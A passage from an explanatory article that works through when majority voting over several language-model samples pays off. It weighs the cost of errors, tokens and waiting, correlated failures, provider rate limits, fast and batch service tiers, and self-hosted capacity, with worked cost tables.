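| 11 in parallel | 30 s | $0.22 | $0.50 | $1.23 | $1.95 |
| 25 in parallel | 34 s | $0.50 | $0.57 | $0.77 | $1.84 |
| 51 in parallel | 39 s | $1.02 | $0.65 | $0.37 | $2.04 |

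(The figures are rounded, so some rows are a cent out.)

Five samples in sequence have the same accuracy and token cost as five in parallel but cost $1.23 more, all of it in waiting.

The best number of samples is reached when two more would cost more than they save. Going from 11 samples to 13 raises accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, which saves $0.088 in errors and costs about $0.054 in tokens and waiting. Going from 25 to 27 raises accuracy by 0.9 points, which saves $0.046 and costs $0.047. With any odd number from 15 to 31, the total cost of errors, tokens and waiting is at most about five cents above the minimum, so a user who knows the prices only roughly loses little.

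When samples are drawn one after another, each extra pair costs about $0.71, but the first pair reduces the cost of errors by only $0.24. A majority vote over three sequential samples would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than about $14.70.

### Changing one price at a time

The table changes one price and leaves the others as they were. All the samples run in parallel.

| Change | Best number of samples | Total at that number | Total for one answer |
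|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| An error costs $2 | 1 | $1.15 | $1.15 |
| An error costs $50 | 107 | $3.77 | $20.35 |
| A sample costs $0.10 | 1 | $2.43 | $2.43 |
| Waiting costs $4 a minute | 1 | $3.35 | $3.35 |
| Waiting is free | 29 | $1.26 | $2.02 |

A single answer becomes the best choice when an error costs less than about $2.20, when a sample costs more than about $0.09, or when waiting costs more than about $3.50 a minute. Each limit holds when the other prices stay the same, but smaller changes in two prices together can have the same effect.

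The best number of samples drops abruptly as waiting gets more expensive. It is still 15 when waiting costs $3 a minute, but just above $3.50 it is one. Going from one sample to five adds six seconds to the wait, and going from five to eleven adds only four, so someone who can accept the delay of a small vote may as well draw more samples.

Treating waiting as free is realistic when the user can do something else. Google suggests starting a new chat while Deep Think works, and it sends a notification when the answer is ready. If a user sat idle for three minutes at $1 a minute, and an error cost $5, Deep Think would have to raise the chance of a right answer by 60 percentage points to make up for the wait. An overnight job can also use the half-price batch service. With samples at $0.01 and no cost for waiting, the best number of samples rises to 51, and the total cost falls to $0.88.

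Longer reasoning makes a single answer the better choice more often. At the same speed and price per token, a sample of 10,000 tokens would take 200 seconds and cost $0.20. Tokens and waiting would each cost ten times as much, so voting would save money only if an error cost more than about $22, assuming the longer answer is still right 60% of the time.

The best number of samples depends as much on the accuracy of a single sample as on the prices. If the model is right 90% of the time, the best number falls to five, because a majority vote of five is already right 99.1% of the time. If the model is right 99% of the time, one sample is best, because voting could add at most one percentage point.

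The same money can buy faster service or more samples. If fast service doubles the price of a sample and cuts the wait to two fifths, a single answer costs $2.17, compared with $2.35 on standard service, and a vote of eleven samples costs $1.87, compared with $1.95. Fast service is cheaper for votes of up to 15 samples. Beyond that, the doubled token price outweighs the time saved. The best vote on standard service, 25 samples for $1.84, is slightly cheaper than the best on fast service, 13 samples for $1.87.

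Voting is pointless in this example if the service is 14 times as fast and six times as expensive. One answer then costs $2.14, and each pair of extra samples costs at least $0.24, which is as much as the first pair saves by reducing errors. (This combination is only an illustration, because OpenAI announced that speed for GPT-5.6 Sol and charges that price multiple for GPT-6 Astra.) Users of such a service are paying for speed because someone is waiting, and would do better to send the occasional difficult question to a slower service and use voting there.

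### When the samples fail together

All these figures assume that the samples are independent and that the right answer is the more likely one. In Anchan and Sen's simple model of shared failures, all the samples copy one draw with probability $\rho$, so a vote keeps only a fraction $1-\rho$ of its advantage over a single answer. This affects the choice of $N$ in the same way as multiplying the price of an error by $1-\rho$.

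If $\rho$ is 0.3, the error can't fall below 12%, the best number of samples drops from 25 to 15, and the total is $2.17. A single answer still costs $2.35, so the vote saves $0.18 instead of $0.51. If $\rho$ is above about 0.56, one answer is the best choice, even with the error price still at $5.

Voting can do worse than this model suggests when some questions are easy and others are misleading. Suppose the language model is right 75% of the time on each of two thirds of the questions and 30% of the time on each of the rest. A single sample is still right 60% of the time on average. A vote of five is right 65.2% of the time and has a total cost of $2.28 per question, the lowest for any number of samples. A vote of eleven is right 67.0% of the time but costs $2.37, slightly more than a single answer. A user who assumed 60% accuracy on every question would draw 25 samples and end up with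 a higher total cost than a user who drew one.

A few dozen test questions with known answers, each sampled ten or twenty times, would reveal such a mixture.

### When parallel samples aren't free

The example assumes any number of samples can start at once. But providers limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute, and a vote over 25 samples multiplies a customer's output by 25. OpenAI counts Fast and standard requests toward the same limit, so paying for faster service doesn't raise it.

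If a limit allows only five samples at a time, a vote of nine needs two rounds, takes about 51 seconds and costs $2.37. A vote of five needs one round and costs $2.12. Five is then the best number of samples, regardless of what the accuracy formula recommends. It is often more useful to find out how many samples can run at once before applying the formula.

OpenAI also restricts how quickly a customer's use of Fast mode can grow. Above one million input tokens a minute, it advises raising the rate by at most 50% every 15 minutes. A service that replaced single answers with votes of five would need about an hour to go from one million tokens a minute to five million. If it goes faster, OpenAI may handle some requests at standard speed and charge the standard price for them.

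Such a downgrade hurts a vote more than it hurts a single answer. If ten of eleven samples finish at the fast speed and the eleventh runs at the normal speed, the vote takes about 20 seconds instead of 12, even though ten of the samples cost double. Software can detect the downgrade because each response includes the name of the service that handled it.

Slow samples can cancel the benefit of voting even without any limit. In the example, a vote of eleven saves $0.40 compared with one answer, so a single sample that delays the result by 24 seconds uses up the whole saving. How long to wait for the last sample depends on the votes already in. With ten of eleven samples finished, the last one can change the result only if the vote is tied 5–5, which happens 20% of the time. Waiting then raises the chance of a right answer from 50% (a coin toss) to 60%, which is worth $0.50, or 30 seconds. Otherwise,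 the software should answer immediately.

The cheapest services are the least certain to have capacity. OpenAI's Flex service, which it is phasing out, costs half the standard rate but sometimes refuses requests when capacity is short. OpenAI's *Flex processing* suggests trying again later or paying the standard price. If three of eleven samples are refused, voting with the remaining eight is less accurate than planned, and retrying until all eleven succeed takes longer.

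A company that runs a model on its own hardware gets no bill for parallel capacity, but on a full server each extra sample takes the place of another request. Suppose a vote of 25 samples delays 24 other users by 20 seconds each, and their time is also worth $1 a minute. Those delays cost $8, while the vote saves its own user $0.51. Even a delay of 1.3 seconds each would cancel the saving.

The company could reduce the number of samples as the queue grows, as the ATEST method does with energy, or run large votes at night. It could also charge its users more for samples at busy times, much as the commercial providers charge more for speed and less for work that can wait.
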